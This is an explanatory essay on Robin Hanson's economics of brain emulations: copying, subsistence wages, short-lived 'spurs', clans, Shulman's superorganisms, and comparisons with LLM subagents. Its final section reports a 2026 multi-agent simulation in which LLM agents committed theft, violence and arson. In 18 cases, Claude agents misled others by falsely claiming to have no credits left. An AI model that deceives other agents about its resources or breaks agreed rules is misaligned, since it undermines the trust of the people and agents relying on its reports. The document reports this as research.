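# Robin Hanson's Age of Em: copying, spurs and clans of emulated minds

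## What is an em, and why would copying it change the economy?

An em, short for brain emulation, is software that reproduces the signal processing of a particular human brain and so behaves like that person. Nobody has built one yet. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has been working out since 1994 how ems would affect wages, growth and daily life. His fullest account is *The Age of Em* (2016, revised 2018). He argues that ems would change the economy because they would be easy to copy, even if they were no smarter than people. A human lawyer takes years to raise and train and can fill only one job, but an em who knows the law could be copied to fill as many jobs as there is hardware to run the copies.

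### Hanson's assumptions and method

Making an em takes a great deal of fast parallel computing, a brain scan at fine spatial and chemical resolution, and a model of how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. This list, from Hanson's conference talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (2012), does not include a theory of how brains think. Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the essay that began this line of work, compares the process to porting a program. A programmer who knows the language of the old code can move it to a new machine without understanding the program.

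Hanson makes several working assumptions about ems. Copying an em onto blank hardware produces a second em with the same memories and habits, and the two diverge from then on. Ems can run at different speeds, from about a millionth of human speed to a million times it, at a cost roughly proportional to speed. Engineers can make only small adjustments to an em's mind, which Hanson calls tweaks, because brains remain poorly understood. In the talk he described the em as a black box, meaning that nobody can cut out the part that does music or merge two copies that have diverged. He also assumes that ems arrive well before other human-level AI, since otherwise there would be little demand for their labour.

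Hanson's name for emulated minds changed over time. The 1994 essay used "uploads". In 1998 Hanson announced a formal growth model that covered uploads and other thinking machines, and in June 2008 he presented the argument to engineers in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. That November he used "bots" in a blog post, Hanson (2008), *Emulations Go Foom*, and suggested "ems" in the comments.

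In the book, Hanson assumes this one technology and applies standard results from economics and other sciences to it, usually supposing competitive markets and light regulation. He uses supply and demand as a reference point for judging what an intervention would change, and does not claim that regulation will be light. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex quotes Hanson's estimate that the analysis will be useful for at least 30% of future situations if its key assumptions hold, and for at least 10% without assuming that they do.

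Alexander doubts the assumption about tweaks. He notes that stimulants already sharpen attention, and that a laboratory could run trials on thousands of identical ems and reload any that came to harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected in 2008 that anyone able to make emulation software a thousand times more efficient could also upgrade the minds it runs. In the book's chapter *Variations*, Hanson expects that after an early burst of exploration the range of workable tweaks will grow slowly and perhaps add little value. If he is wrong, the economics of copying still holds, because a heavily modified worker is as easy to duplicate as an unmodified one. His predictions of how ems behave would be weakened much more, because they rely on evidence about ordinary people.

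### The contract lawyer

The 1994 essay makes the copying argument with the example of an em who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy would start without them. Hanson first supposes that she is neutral about whether more beings like her exist, so her decision depends on whether the copy's life would be worth living. She might well agree if the copy's wages, plus interest on whatever money it starts with, would cover some minimum standard of living.

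The copy may be able to pay for itself, without a benefactor. If contract lawyers earn well above her minimum, the copy can borrow the price of its hardware, repay the loan out of its wages and still consider its life worth living. The lender makes a profit and the original pays nothing. A copy would give her more company but also more competition for her work. Her feelings about this change how high the copy's expected income must be for her to agree, but some income is high enough.

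Many ems, perhaps most, would refuse. Their refusal does little to hold wages up, because an em who accepts the reasoning will keep accepting it as long as pay stays above her threshold, and so will her copies. One willing lawyer can supply as many lawyers as lenders will finance. Hanson adds in a footnote that there must be enough willing ems that they cannot conspire to keep their wages high. If there are, competition drives the wage down to near the lowest that any capable copier accepts. The profession grows, and copies of one woman make up a large fraction of it, but lawyers who want higher pay lose their work.

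The lowest acceptable sum then falls further. Lenders look for borrowers who will repay, so they favor capable people with modest demands, and the copies of those people multiply. Hanson expects this selection to remove spending that does not raise long-run productivity enough to cover its cost. The cuts stop at a floor where a poorer life would reduce an em's output so much that she could no longer afford even that life. Pay near the floor is a subsistence wage, which for an em roughly covers the hardware, energy and services she needs to run. Hanson estimates in the book that by the time 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and 1,000 useful tweaks exist, almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and supporting utilities. A thousand people is a tiny part of humanity, so nearly everyone could decline to take part without changing the outcome.

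Wages would take time to fall. Jobs differ, and people learn most of them by watching and working with colleagues, so a labour market cannot absorb many newcomers at once. Early ems would also lack good bodies, which is why Hanson thought in 1994 that janitors would be safe for longer than programmers. In creative trades, a workforce of one person's copies might do worse because they think alike.

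### What training costs when copies share it

If no em has experience in a trade, only the cost of training the first one protects that trade from em competition. This protection is weak because the cost can be spread over many copies. Suppose, using invented figures, that hardware costs $1 an hour, training an em costs $1 million, and each copy works 2,000 hours before its skills go out of date. If the trained em works alone, training adds $500 to the cost of every hour. If 10,000 copies work, they put in 20 million hours, so training adds only 5 cents and an hour of skilled labour costs $1.05. A rival who trained a different em and won half that market would need to add only 10 cents an hour to recover the $1 million, so a supplier who tried to charge $5 would soon face competition.

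The result depends on the size of the market. In a speciality with work for only ten copies, the same training would add $50 an hour, and whoever paid for it would have to charge more to recover the expense. Hanson compared this to software, which is expensive to write and nearly free to reproduce. He expected trained ems to charge well above the cost of running one more copy wherever a large training bill had to be recouped. He also thought some families of copies might decide centrally how many copies to make, to control prices. The book's factor of four leaves room for such margins.

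### The growth model behind the argument

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, put the same reasoning into a standard model of economic growth. Output Y depends on the general level of technology A, labour L, ordinary computers M and all other capital K:

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. Labour is human work, H, plus the work, U, of machines intelligent enough to replace humans. While such machines cost more than they could earn, nobody builds them, so U is zero. Computers then complement people, and wages rise with output per head, which matches experience so far.

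But computer prices keep falling, and at some point a machine worker becomes a good investment. Investors then build machine workers until one more of them earns the same as one more ordinary computer. From then on, the wage equals P · (I + d), where P is the price of computers, I the interest rate and d the yearly rate at which computer prices decline. If I and d stay constant, wages fall exactly as fast as computer prices, which Hanson assumes halve every two years.

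Growth speeds up when machine workers appear. Hanson's conservative parameters are α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, with human population growing at 1.5% a year and general technology at 1%. Before machine workers, the economy grows by 4.3% a year and doubles in 16 years. Afterwards it grows by 45% a year and doubles in 18 months. Part of the increase comes from falling computer prices, which affect inputs with a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.02 because computers now supply labour too. The rest comes from reinvestment, because the economy can now spend its output on making workers as well as machines.

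These figures are quite sensitive to small changes in the inputs. Raising the three exponents by a fifth brings the doubling time below six months. If customers insist on human service for some things, so that human labour keeps a weight of 0.05, the doubling time is 27 months and human wages rise along with output. Hanson calls the exercise conservative because he holds the pace of technical progress fixed and assumes diminishing returns. But he also leaves out depreciation and assumes new capital is productive as soon as it is paid for, and both choices overstate growth. The model gives good reason to expect a large acceleration, but its growth rate is far below the one he later adopted in the book.

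### A doubling every few weeks

In the book, Hanson estimates that an em economy would double every few weeks, and he uses one month as his working figure. One argument for this is that machine shops today need roughly one to three months to produce a mass of machines comparable to those they contain. The supply of people keeps the whole economy from doubling that fast. In his 2012 talk, Hanson remarked that a worker given 1,000 machines is not much more productive than one given 500. Ems would remove this limit because factories could make workers as quickly as machines.

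The other argument is historical. Estimates in IEEE Spectrum suggest that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging and about every 900 years under farming, and that the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. Growth therefore sped up roughly 250-fold, then 60-fold. Hanson concludes that a third jump of similar size would bring the doubling time to between a week and a month. Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives a slower range of about three weeks to three months.

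Bryan Caplan, an economist who otherwise admires Hanson, called monthly doubling of the economy the book's craziest claim. In an Econlib post (2016), he listed zoning, regulation, natural resources and location as bottlenecks, along with any crucial task that ems do badly and humans must do at human pace. He wrote that he would be amazed if ems even doubled the economy's annual growth rate. Hanson replied that a sceptic could have said the same before farming and before industry, and that such obstacles delayed those eras but didn't prevent them. In a second Econlib post (2016), Caplan answered that monthly doubling means clearing an accelerating series of bottlenecks, with more of them the faster the economy grows.

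Caplan is more convincing than Hanson on the precise growth rate. Two earlier jumps are weak evidence for the size of a third, and Hanson himself calls them a weak clue. The factory figure measures how fast a machine shop works once it has a site, power and materials, which Caplan expects to run short. But the wage argument doesn't depend on monthly doubling. If scarce land or power limited growth, ems would pay more for them and have higher running costs, but competition between copies would still push their pay towards those costs. In *What the Future Holds*, on Bet On It, Caplan himself describes it as a shared conclusion that intelligent machines will vastly outnumber humans and earn only enough to subsist.

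The speed of em minds plays almost no part in Hanson's growth estimate, because faster ems cost more to run. An em at 1,000 times human speed needs about 1,000 times the hardware, which could instead run 1,000 ems at human speed, so a dollar spent on computing buys roughly the same amount of work either way. On his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson discussed the claim that a million first-rate researchers, each running a million times faster than a human, could finish three centuries of AI research in a tenth of a second. Such a team would cost as much as a trillion ems at human speed, and the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could pay for it.

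Hanson argues that research gives diminishing returns. Where economists have measured it, progress seems to grow more like the square root of the number of researchers, so a hundredfold increase in staff would bring a tenfold increase in progress. Hanson also says that most innovation comes from outside formal research. The evidence here is weaker than the cost argument. Alexander checked a study that the book cites on this point and found that it was about government funding of crop research. Speed also has some value that greater numbers lack, because some work has to be done in sequence. But if much of the growth comes from building more ems, as Hanson expects, the pace of research matters less to his estimate than it would in today's economy.

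### Could law or agreement limit copying?

Wages fall only if willing ems can copy themselves. A government could forbid copying, or allow only new ems that start with enough money to live without working, and either rule would keep wages up while it held. Hanson thinks it would not hold without "global and draconian enforcement", because the wealth to be gained from cheap machine workers would create a black market. One country that permits copying can supply the rest, just as one willing em can supply a profession. In the book, he grants that strong global coordination could prevent the fall in wages, but says it would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. A private agreement among ems has the same problem on a smaller scale, since it raises the reward for anyone who stays outside it.

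Carl Shulman, who argued with Hanson in the comments on *Emulations Go Foom*, found tight control much more likely. He doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave the first successful project in private hands. He argued that a state with a large share of the world's computing hardware could scan only people it trusted, test their copies for loyalty, and use them to watch everyone else. Hanson answered that for-profit projects would choose people for sanity and earning power, that even twins fight and ideologues split into factions, and that technical secrets leak. Part of their disagreement is about how well copies of one person would stay united. Hanson calls all the ems descended from one human a clan.

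Hanson's answer works for a world of competing firms, but it is less convincing if a state seizes the leading project before anyone has sold an em, because there would then be no market in copies to push wages down. The state Shulman describes would also provide the enforcement that Hanson says is needed to limit copying. The forecast of subsistence wages therefore depends both on the economics and on the political assumption that no government or alliance gains that much control early on.

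### Who gains and who loses

People who own capital would benefit from ems. Hanson expects the wealth of people who hold land, or who own businesses that build, maintain or supply the machines, to grow about as fast as the economy. People who live on their wages would lose, because competition from ems would push human pay below what a human needs to live on, except in jobs where customers want a person. In 2008 Hanson put wages at about two-thirds of all income in rich countries.

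Humans as a group could still become very rich, since in the model their consumption rises rapidly if they keep a fixed fraction of all capital. But that wealth could be divided unevenly, and people with no investments would have nothing to grow, even if the economy doubled every month. In 1994 Hanson wrote that for most people to come out ahead, they would need to hold a broad mix of assets, including shares in the firms that lend to ems, and the law would have to let those firms collect on their loans. He advised readers to diversify, and even to look for ways to sell part of their future wages. He conceded that many people would not do so and would later demand that politicians fix their mistake.

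If politicians had to act, Hanson preferred taxing ems and their copies, and giving the proceeds to those who lose out, over a ban. Total wealth would then grow more slowly than under free copying but faster than without ems. He noted that, per head, such a tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich, because each copy has so little. He does not regard the copies as victims, because they descend from people who preferred many poorer copies to a single richer one, and their poverty need not involve hunger, sickness or pain.

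The human owners are less certain to keep what they own. Hanson hopes that ems would leave human property alone, as workers today leave retirees their savings, because both groups would depend on the same legal and financial systems. Caplan replied that ems live so fast that many generations pass in one human year. If each generation has a 0.5% chance of seizing human wealth, he calculated, the chance over the year is around 40%, which implies about a hundred generations. Hanson answered that he had offered a reasonable hope, not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what happens after the em era, which he expects to last a year or two.

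## What is a spur, and when does a short-lived copy pay?

A spur is a copy that an em makes for a short task. It ends or retires when the task is done, and the original does not keep its memories. An em on a subsistence wage pays for every hour it runs, even asleep, and a spur avoids most of that expense. It also starts with everything the original knows, so it needs no training or briefing. Hanson expects ems to make spurs at the start of the workday and end or retire them by its close. He also expects spurs to do most em work, with many tasks taking about an hour as the spur experiences it.

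Ending a spur means deleting it. A retired spur keeps running at a much lower speed, which costs proportionately less.

### Where the saving comes from

Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, mostly because they don't need to rest. He suggests that ordinary ems might work 12 of the 24 hours in each subjective day, so each hour of work takes two hours of running time. A spur copied from a rested em can work for its whole short life, so each hour of work takes only one. If the ordinary em also takes two days off in seven, it works 60 hours out of 168, and each hour of work takes 2.8 hours of running time. Its eventual retirement adds a little more to the cost.

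An em still has to rest before it is copied, but one rested em can supply many spurs. In his 2017 TED talk, *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson describes an em plumber who remembers working only two hours a day for 20 years. Each day the plumber split into a thousand copies, each copy did a two-hour job, and only one of them went on to the next day. Together the copies worked 2,000 hours, and the survivor spent the other 22 hours of its day at leisure or asleep, so about 99% of their combined running time was work. A plumber who kept the same hours without copies would run for 12 hours for each hour worked. With only ten copies, the plumber would work 20 hours and run for 42, which is no less running time per hour of work than one em needs if it works a 12-hour day.

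### When a spur is worth making

The original learns nothing from a task its spur does. An Econlib reader asked Hanson why anyone would leave an em running after it had done its job, giving the example of an em chef whom the user switches on for one recipe. Hanson replied that in many jobs workers learn useful things over time about their customers, tools and suppliers.

Comparing the saving with the loss gives a rule for when to use a spur. Let c be the cost of running an em for one subjective hour, k the number of hours an ordinary em must run for each hour it works, and h the length of the task in hours. The original also needs some time, r, to take in the spur's report, and would have gained knowledge worth V by doing the task itself. If the original makes enough spurs that its own rest adds little to the cost of each, a spur is the better choice when

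(k − 1) · c · h > V + k · c · r

Suppose running an em costs $1 an hour and k is 2. A spur saves $3 on a three-hour task. If its report takes 15 minutes to read, reading costs the original 50 cents, so the spur pays unless what the original would have learned from doing the task is worth more than $2.50. When there is nothing to learn, the spur pays if the task takes more than twice as long as reading the report.

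The value of a lesson depends on how many later copies will use it. A trick that saves an em one minute saves about 167 hours if 10,000 later copies each use it once. Trainees whom employers plan to copy widely should therefore do their own work instead of sending spurs, while an em close to retirement loses little by sending them. If a spur learns something valuable, its owner can keep it running and retire the original instead. The owner has to choose between them because copies that have diverged cannot merge.

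A spur also stops being cheap if it runs for too long, because it tires as its original would, and once it has to sleep it costs as much as any other em. Spurs create a social problem too, because the original won't remember the time a colleague spent with its spur. Hanson expects ems to solve this by copying whole teams together, so that members work with each other and then end or retire at the same time.

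### Work that depends on forgetting

In some jobs, the reason to use a spur is that its memories are lost when it ends. An auditor who reads a company's files today remembers its trade secrets, so the company has to trust that auditor for years. An em auditor could send a spur that reads everything, reports only whether the accounts are honest, and then ends. Hanson suggests the same arrangement for counselling and police work, where a spur could search private records and report only the crimes it found.

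Hanson extends the idea to what he calls a safe. Suppose a president wants to invade a country for reasons that are state secrets, and a citizen doubts that the reasons are good. Each makes a spur, and the two spurs enter a sealed computing environment. The president's spur explains the secret and shows the evidence. The citizen's spur questions it, then sends out a single bit, yes or no, on whether the case was convincing. The system then erases everything inside. The citizen learns no secrets but gets the verdict of a copy who had all the same values and knowledge an hour earlier.

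The one-bit limit protects the secret. In *Bits Of Secrets*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson warned that if the box also reported how confident the spur was, or how long the conversation took, the spur could use those details to encode part of what it had learned. A confidence score from 0 to 100 could carry almost seven bits, enough to pick out one name from a list of a hundred. Even a perfect box leaks some information. An offer to use the safe suggests that there is something to hide, and outsiders might work out which sources the spurs consulted by checking which ones had become quicker to access.

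Repeated use would also weaken the protection, since twenty different questions about the same secret yield twenty bits. The citizen also has to trust whoever built the safe, and forged evidence that the spur cannot check later can mislead it. So the safe would work best when the spur can test the evidence from inside, such as a mathematical proof or a set of accounts.

### Is ending a spur a death?

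Hanson compares a spur to someone who takes a drug at the start of a party, knowing that it will erase their memory of the evening. Late in the night, that person might think "I'm about to die", because nobody tomorrow will remember being there, or they might think that they will carry on as usual and just forget one night. Hanson predicts that spurs will take the second view. He doesn't defend it as philosophically correct, but expects it to spread because it helps ems get along in a competitive world. An em whose spurs panic or refuse to stop costs more to employ, so employers copy someone else. Hanson had already predicted in the abstract of his 1994 essay that most uploads would come to value life even when it is hard or short.

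*Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book in Reason magazine, quotes Hanson's comparison of ems with software. Erasing every copy of a trained em might be a great loss, Hanson writes, but deleting a copy made a few hours ago is usually a small loss. The reviewer was not persuaded, and expected serious conflict because each spur would be a fully aware mind with its own identity. But he conceded that a spur with only enough computing time for its task would have little chance to rebel.

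The party comparison is accurate about how much memory is lost, but a spur has more to gain by objecting than a partygoer does. The partygoer will wake up tomorrow either way, whereas the spur could live for years if somebody paid for its hardware. Competition also does less to make spurs content than Hanson suggests. It favours ems whose spurs work well, and if a spur did excellent work and was miserable only in its last five minutes, its misery would cost its employer nothing. The original would not remember those minutes and would learn of them only by watching a recording. Selection should therefore remove dread that spoils the work or stops ems from making spurs, but it need not remove dread that does neither.

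On the forum LessWrong, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, raised the broader problem of mass death among copies who want to live. A spur has at least agreed to end, as far as its original can agree for it. But an em on a subsistence wage earns only enough to keep running, so a spell of low pay could end one who never agreed to that. Armstrong said he preferred better lives to more lives, and that he would accept a future without himself or any copy of him to avoid this one.

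Hanson answered that almost any competitive world contains a lot of death if death is defined broadly, and that ems need not feel terror, because that depends on their psychology and how they think about ending. He also said that adding trillions of ems with lives worth living to the existing billions of humans sounded good to him. The first answer addresses fear, but Armstrong's complaint was that copies would lose lives they wanted to keep, even if they were calm about it. The second does address his complaint, but it succeeds only if many extra lives can make up for many of them being cut short, which Armstrong denied.

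### Would selection go further than Hanson expects?

Bryan Caplan argued that competition would change ems much more than Hanson allows. In his June 2016 review, he asked why employers who can choose whom to copy would not choose the most robot-like people, humble workaholics with almost no personal life. He added that owners could motivate ems with pain or the threat of death, as Stalin's government did with its nuclear scientists. In a July 2016 post on Econlib, he described how an employer might make a few dozen copies of a worker, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, record what they achieve, and then demand the same performance from every other copy. In *Robin's Turing Test*, on Bet On It, Caplan wrote that docile slaves are the most profitable because their owners spend nothing on frightening them into obedience.

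Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias, in *Caplan on Age of Em*, that working habits have already varied a great deal without making people unrecognisable. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and employees today accept more open ranking at work than most foragers or farmers would have. He did not rule out slavery, but saw no good reason to expect it for most ems. He argued that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine and physical work, and do not drive the few hundred most productive people alive, who are his model for ems. In the book he adds that owning an em would bring little profit, since a free one already works for close to its running costs.

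Hanson then challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book, and Caplan judged them 80% wrong. In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson used the same list of complaints and put the figure at 63%. He said that half of that 63% assumed ems with no human personality, who never disagree and form groups only on command. By that count, roughly a third of the claims on those pages depend on how docile ems turn out.

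Hanson has the better evidence about skilled and creative work, where employers need initiative. Caplan's testing scheme is harder to dismiss, because no employer in history could run the same worker many times under different threats and keep the results. Caplan's objection doesn't undermine the economic case for spurs, since a docile em would make them more readily and cause less trouble at the end. But it weakens any argument that spurs must be content because they don't protest, since employers may have picked minds that never complain, however they are treated.

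### How LLM subagents differ from spurs

Large language models (LLMs) already hand work to short-lived copies. An LLM instance is one running session of a model, and many instances can run at once from the same stored weights, the numbers that training produces. A subagent is an instance that another instance starts to do part of a task. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) describes Claude Research, an Anthropic system in which a lead agent sends subagents to investigate different parts of a question. On Anthropic's internal test of research tasks, the system beat a single instance of Claude Opus 4 by 90.2%. Running a model costs more the more tokens, or small pieces of text, it reads and writes, and the system used 3.75 times as many as the single instance. Its performance per token was therefore about half that of the single instance.

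Spurs do the same work for less money, while LLM subagents add to the cost. Spurs save money by avoiding the need for rest, but an LLM instance does not sleep, so k is 1 and the left side of the inequality is zero. A subagent therefore has to justify its cost with a better or faster answer. If a single agent costs $1 for a question and a team costs $3.75, the team is worth using when the improvement is worth more than $2.75 to whoever asked.

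Part of the improvement comes from working in parallel. Subagents can try several approaches at once when it's unclear which will work, and Epoch AI cites a reduction of up to 90% in research time on complex questions. The rest comes from giving each subagent its own context, the text that an instance can draw on while it works. Suppose a job has five independent parts and each produces 20,000 tokens. An instance that does them in order starts the fifth part with 80,000 tokens from the first four, which take up memory and may confuse it. If five subagents split the job, each starts with a short context. To use as many tokens as the whole team, a single instance would have had to handle long contexts better than models could in August 2025.

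The short context also has a disadvantage. A spur remembers the whole project, but a subagent has the model's general skills and often knows only what the lead agent put in its brief about the job. If the lead leaves out something important, the subagent may not realise it. Starting each subagent with the lead's full transcript would make it much more like a spur, but it would then carry all the text that separate contexts are meant to avoid.

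For this reason, subagents help most with work that divides into parts needing little shared context. Epoch AI called it an open question how many tasks divide this way, though it expected that most economically valuable work does. In programming, for example, several instances editing the same code can undo each other's changes unless they work on separate files or copies. Models also had trouble deciding how many subagents to use. Epoch AI mentions a tendency to start 50 on a simple task, and Anthropic's instructions to the lead agent fixed the number for each kind of task. Epoch AI expected developers to replace such instructions by training models to decide for themselves when to delegate and how to coordinate.

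## Would copies of one mind form clans that trust each other?

Hanson expects about 1,000 clans, each made up of copies of one scanned human, to earn most of the wages in an em economy. Each clan would go by a single name, such as "John". Clan members would be about as exceptional as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. He also expects copies to trust their clan more than people now trust their families or even an identical twin. If he is right, a million Johns would act more like one large economic and political body than like separate workers.

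### Why so few clans?

Copying lets the best worker in a trade do almost any amount of the work. In *Boost For Being Best*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson estimates how far ahead that worker would be. If ability follows a normal distribution, the best of ten billion people is about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean, but only about 0.15 above the second best. Using the spread of wages today, he estimates that the best person at a task produces four to five times as much as the median person, but only a little over 3% more than the runner-up. An average worker therefore could not compete with copies of the best one, but the top few clans would remain close rivals.

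Writing earlier on Overcoming Bias, Hanson compared occupations to product categories. A few large brands dominate most categories, though none of the 1,171 American food and sporting goods brands in one set of data had more than 75% of its market. He expected a few clans to dominate each occupation in the same way, and no clan to make up more than about a third of all ems. He also thought ems might prefer to deal with types they know well, as foragers did, which would help common clans and hurt rare ones.

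That post predicted a few hundred clans, not 1,000, and the book considers a much larger number as one of its variations. The exact figure is a guess, but the case for concentration is stronger because it requires only cheap copying and employers who care about small differences in output.

### What clan members would do together

Hanson expects clans to act as units in finance, liability, wage bargaining, consumer purchasing and politics. This makes sense because one copy's behavior helps predict another's. A lender considering a new copy of John can look up how thousands of earlier copies repaid their loans. If the clan guarantees his debts and pays for the harm he does, the other copies have a reason to watch him, and they know better than anyone what tempts him.

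Clans would have to maintain this trust. Hanson expects them to stop members from arguing or competing with each other and keep them mostly apart, since he thinks copies bond better when they seldom meet. A clan could still advise its members through a voice in their heads, using statistics on how similar copies fared in similar situations.

Wage bargaining would put the most strain on a clan. Even under severe competition, the best clan can charge a premium for what it produces beyond the next best clan. Hanson estimates that this premium would give each member about 20 more minutes of leisure a day. But the clan gets it only if its members do not bid against each other. A reader on Overcoming Bias asked why a copy facing deletion for lack of work would refuse a lower wage, since the clan could threaten it with nothing worse.

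Hanson's draft relies on selection, in which clans that cannot hold a common wage fail to recover fixed costs, such as training and marketing, and disappear. That explains why the surviving clans would be disciplined, but not how. The reader suggested that a clan might own its members and sign their contracts for them. A clan that controlled the hardware and the stored copies could keep wages up without anyone's goodwill, but it would then act more like an employer than a trusting family.

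### Clans, firms and teams

An em belongs to a clan by descent and a firm by employment. A firm needs many kinds of skill, so it would hire from many clans. A successful clan would also supply many firms. Hanson expects em firms to be larger and better managed than today's, with narrower job roles. He thinks a clan's reputation, and any shares it buys in the firm, would help the firm trust its workers. The firm could then teach them its own way of working, and they would spend less effort gaming its evaluations.

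Hanson expects ems to take their clan for granted and identify more with their job and team, so an em's everyday loyalty might go mainly to its team. He expects employers to copy whole teams mainly where many employers need the same kind of work. Members of such a team would mostly socialise with each other. In smaller markets, colleagues would coordinate less over when they start and end. Good teams would usually mix clans to include different styles of thinking, so an em might feel closer to a teammate from another clan who was copied with it than to a million members of its own clan.

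Divided loyalties lead to favouritism. A John who manages a department may hire another John when a Mary would do the job better. Hanson thinks this would be a bigger problem than family nepotism is today, and would also make expert advice less reliable. On Overcoming Bias, he compares it to the rise of industry, when firms and cities had to weaken the strong family clans that farming societies relied on, so that people could move, change jobs and deal fairly with outsiders. He expects em firms and cities to give up some cooperation between copies for the same reason, and to avoid depending on any one clan.

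Clans would cause trouble in politics too. Hanson predicts that shifting coalitions of clans may dominate firms and cities, with high costs from lobbying and policy changes. He says giving each em one vote would work badly. One obvious reason is that a clan could win an election by making more copies. Weighting votes by speed would remove that advantage, because running more, slower copies on the same hardware would add no votes. But the authorities would have to monitor ems intrusively to know how fast each one was running.

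### Shulman's case for superorganisms

Carl Shulman expects copies to become much more united than this. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), he argues that competition favours superorganisms, groups of related ems whose members will each sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

Such a group could save each worker's state regularly, find the moment when the worker was most productive, and start a fresh copy from that moment for every short task. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. For a longer job, a worker could first learn the background, and the group could then save the worker's state again and start copies from it for the remaining pieces. These copies are much like Hanson's spurs, but Shulman doubts that ems who cared mainly about themselves would accept deletion so readily.

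The group could also experiment with training by teaching thousands or millions of copies in different ways, testing them, building the next generation from the best and deleting the rest. It could test changes to the emulation software in the same way, even if most of them damaged the mind. These improvements build on each other, whereas copying a mind at its peak raises output only once.

The group could select copies for loyalty as well as skill. It would put them through staged situations and inspect their software, then keep a saved state that had proved trustworthy. Experience might later change a copy's values, so members would agree to end after a limited time and be replaced by fresh copies of the saved state.

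Shared aims would also let a group limit its own numbers without patents. Suppose, with invented figures, that ems cost $1 an hour to run and ordinary ems earn exactly that. A $1 billion training programme produces an em who does $1.20 worth of work an hour. If her copies multiply freely, competition between them drives their pay down to running costs and nobody recovers the $1 billion. If they limit their numbers enough to keep their pay at $1.20, each earns 20 cents an hour above running costs, and two million copies working 2,500 hours a year would repay the $1 billion in one year. Shulman thinks patents could also limit copying in principle, but that pirates would have an unprecedented incentive to copy skilled ems, because labour is a much larger business cost than software.

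Ordinary self-interest could start the process. If an em makes two copies and cares equally about both, she will want them to care about each other and could use the same training methods to encourage it. Once wages barely cover running costs, even a modest advantage lets one group outbid others for hardware.

Shulman also applies the argument to war. If one power could destroy another by striking first, but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation, people who value their own lives would not attack. A superorganism might, because it could replace its losses with new copies. Shulman warns that such groups could support a permanent tyranny, but also suggests that rival states could use joint teams of loyal copies to enforce treaties on dangerous technology.

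### Hanson's reply, and what would settle it

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson agrees that shared values help people coordinate, but he doubts that they are easy to maintain. He reads Shulman as treating a mind's values like a small file that every copy can easily store. Hanson thinks values may be mixed up with everything else a mind learns, so that copies who adapt to different work also come to want different things. Finding and correcting these differences could take a lot of work. He points out that species and human organisations enforce loyalty much better in small groups than in large ones, and that even people with identical values can coordinate badly.

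He also thinks constant resets would slow innovation. If one central em allows only brief copies of itself, nobody can combine what those copies learn at different tasks, and an em who is best on average may be worse at each job than a specialist. Evolution has long favoured people who fit into loyal teams, so selecting for even greater loyalty might reduce some other ability, such as mental agility.

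Hanson argues that contracts, property rights and trade would achieve most of the gains anyway. Before being copied, an em can agree that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay to live. Clans need property rights in any case to stop other clans from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same rules inside a clan adds little cost. He concedes that when all the workers for a range of tasks are copies of one intensely trained em, they will coordinate somewhat better.

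Hanson's point about specialists works well against a group that keeps only one saved mind, but a superorganism could save a lawyer, an engineer and a thousand other specialists, and update each as it learned. It couldn't combine the lawyer's lessons with the engineer's, but neither could an ordinary em firm. The superorganism would still have to retest every specialist's loyalty after each round of learning. The dispute therefore depends partly on how quickly values drift and how hard they are to check, and nobody can measure either without ems.

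It also depends on the law, because Hanson's contracts need courts that can enforce them, while Shulman's groups gain the most where courts are weak or absent. Hanson's reply therefore doesn't answer the example of war, since no court can make two hostile states keep a bargain.

Hanson says that shared values may not improve coordination by much, but the severe competition he expects makes this position harder to defend. He estimates that only about 3% separates the best clan from the second best, so a net gain of a few percent could decide which clans survive. For his position to hold, contracts would have to capture nearly all the benefits of shared values, or loyalty would need costs that cancel out the rest. His evidence for such costs is thin. Evolution shaped human loyalty in groups of people who were only partly related, and the best level of loyalty among exact copies could be higher.

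### Do copies of one language model trust each other?

LLM agents allow a limited test of clan trust. Agents running on the same model start with the same dispositions, as copied ems would, but they have no memory of a shared life. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) put ten agents into each of five simulated towns for 15 days. The agents had more than 120 tools and different roles, such as scientist or conflict mediator. They could pass laws with 70% of the vote, and they died if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove them. The rules banned theft, violence, arson and deception. Four towns each used a different model for all their agents, and the fifth mixed the four models. For each model, the table gives violence, theft and arson as a share of its agents' actions.

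| Model | Survivors in its own town | Violation rate in its own town | Violation rate in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Sharing a model did not reliably produce trust. The Grok agents all died within four days, and Grok agents broke the rules about ten times as often among themselves as in the mixed town. The Claude agents passed nearly everything they voted on and committed no crimes, but in 18 cases confirmed by credit records, one of them misled the others about its resources, typically by claiming to have no credits left when it still had some. In the mixed town, where only three of the ten agents survived, the Gemini agents had widely different violation rates of 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%.

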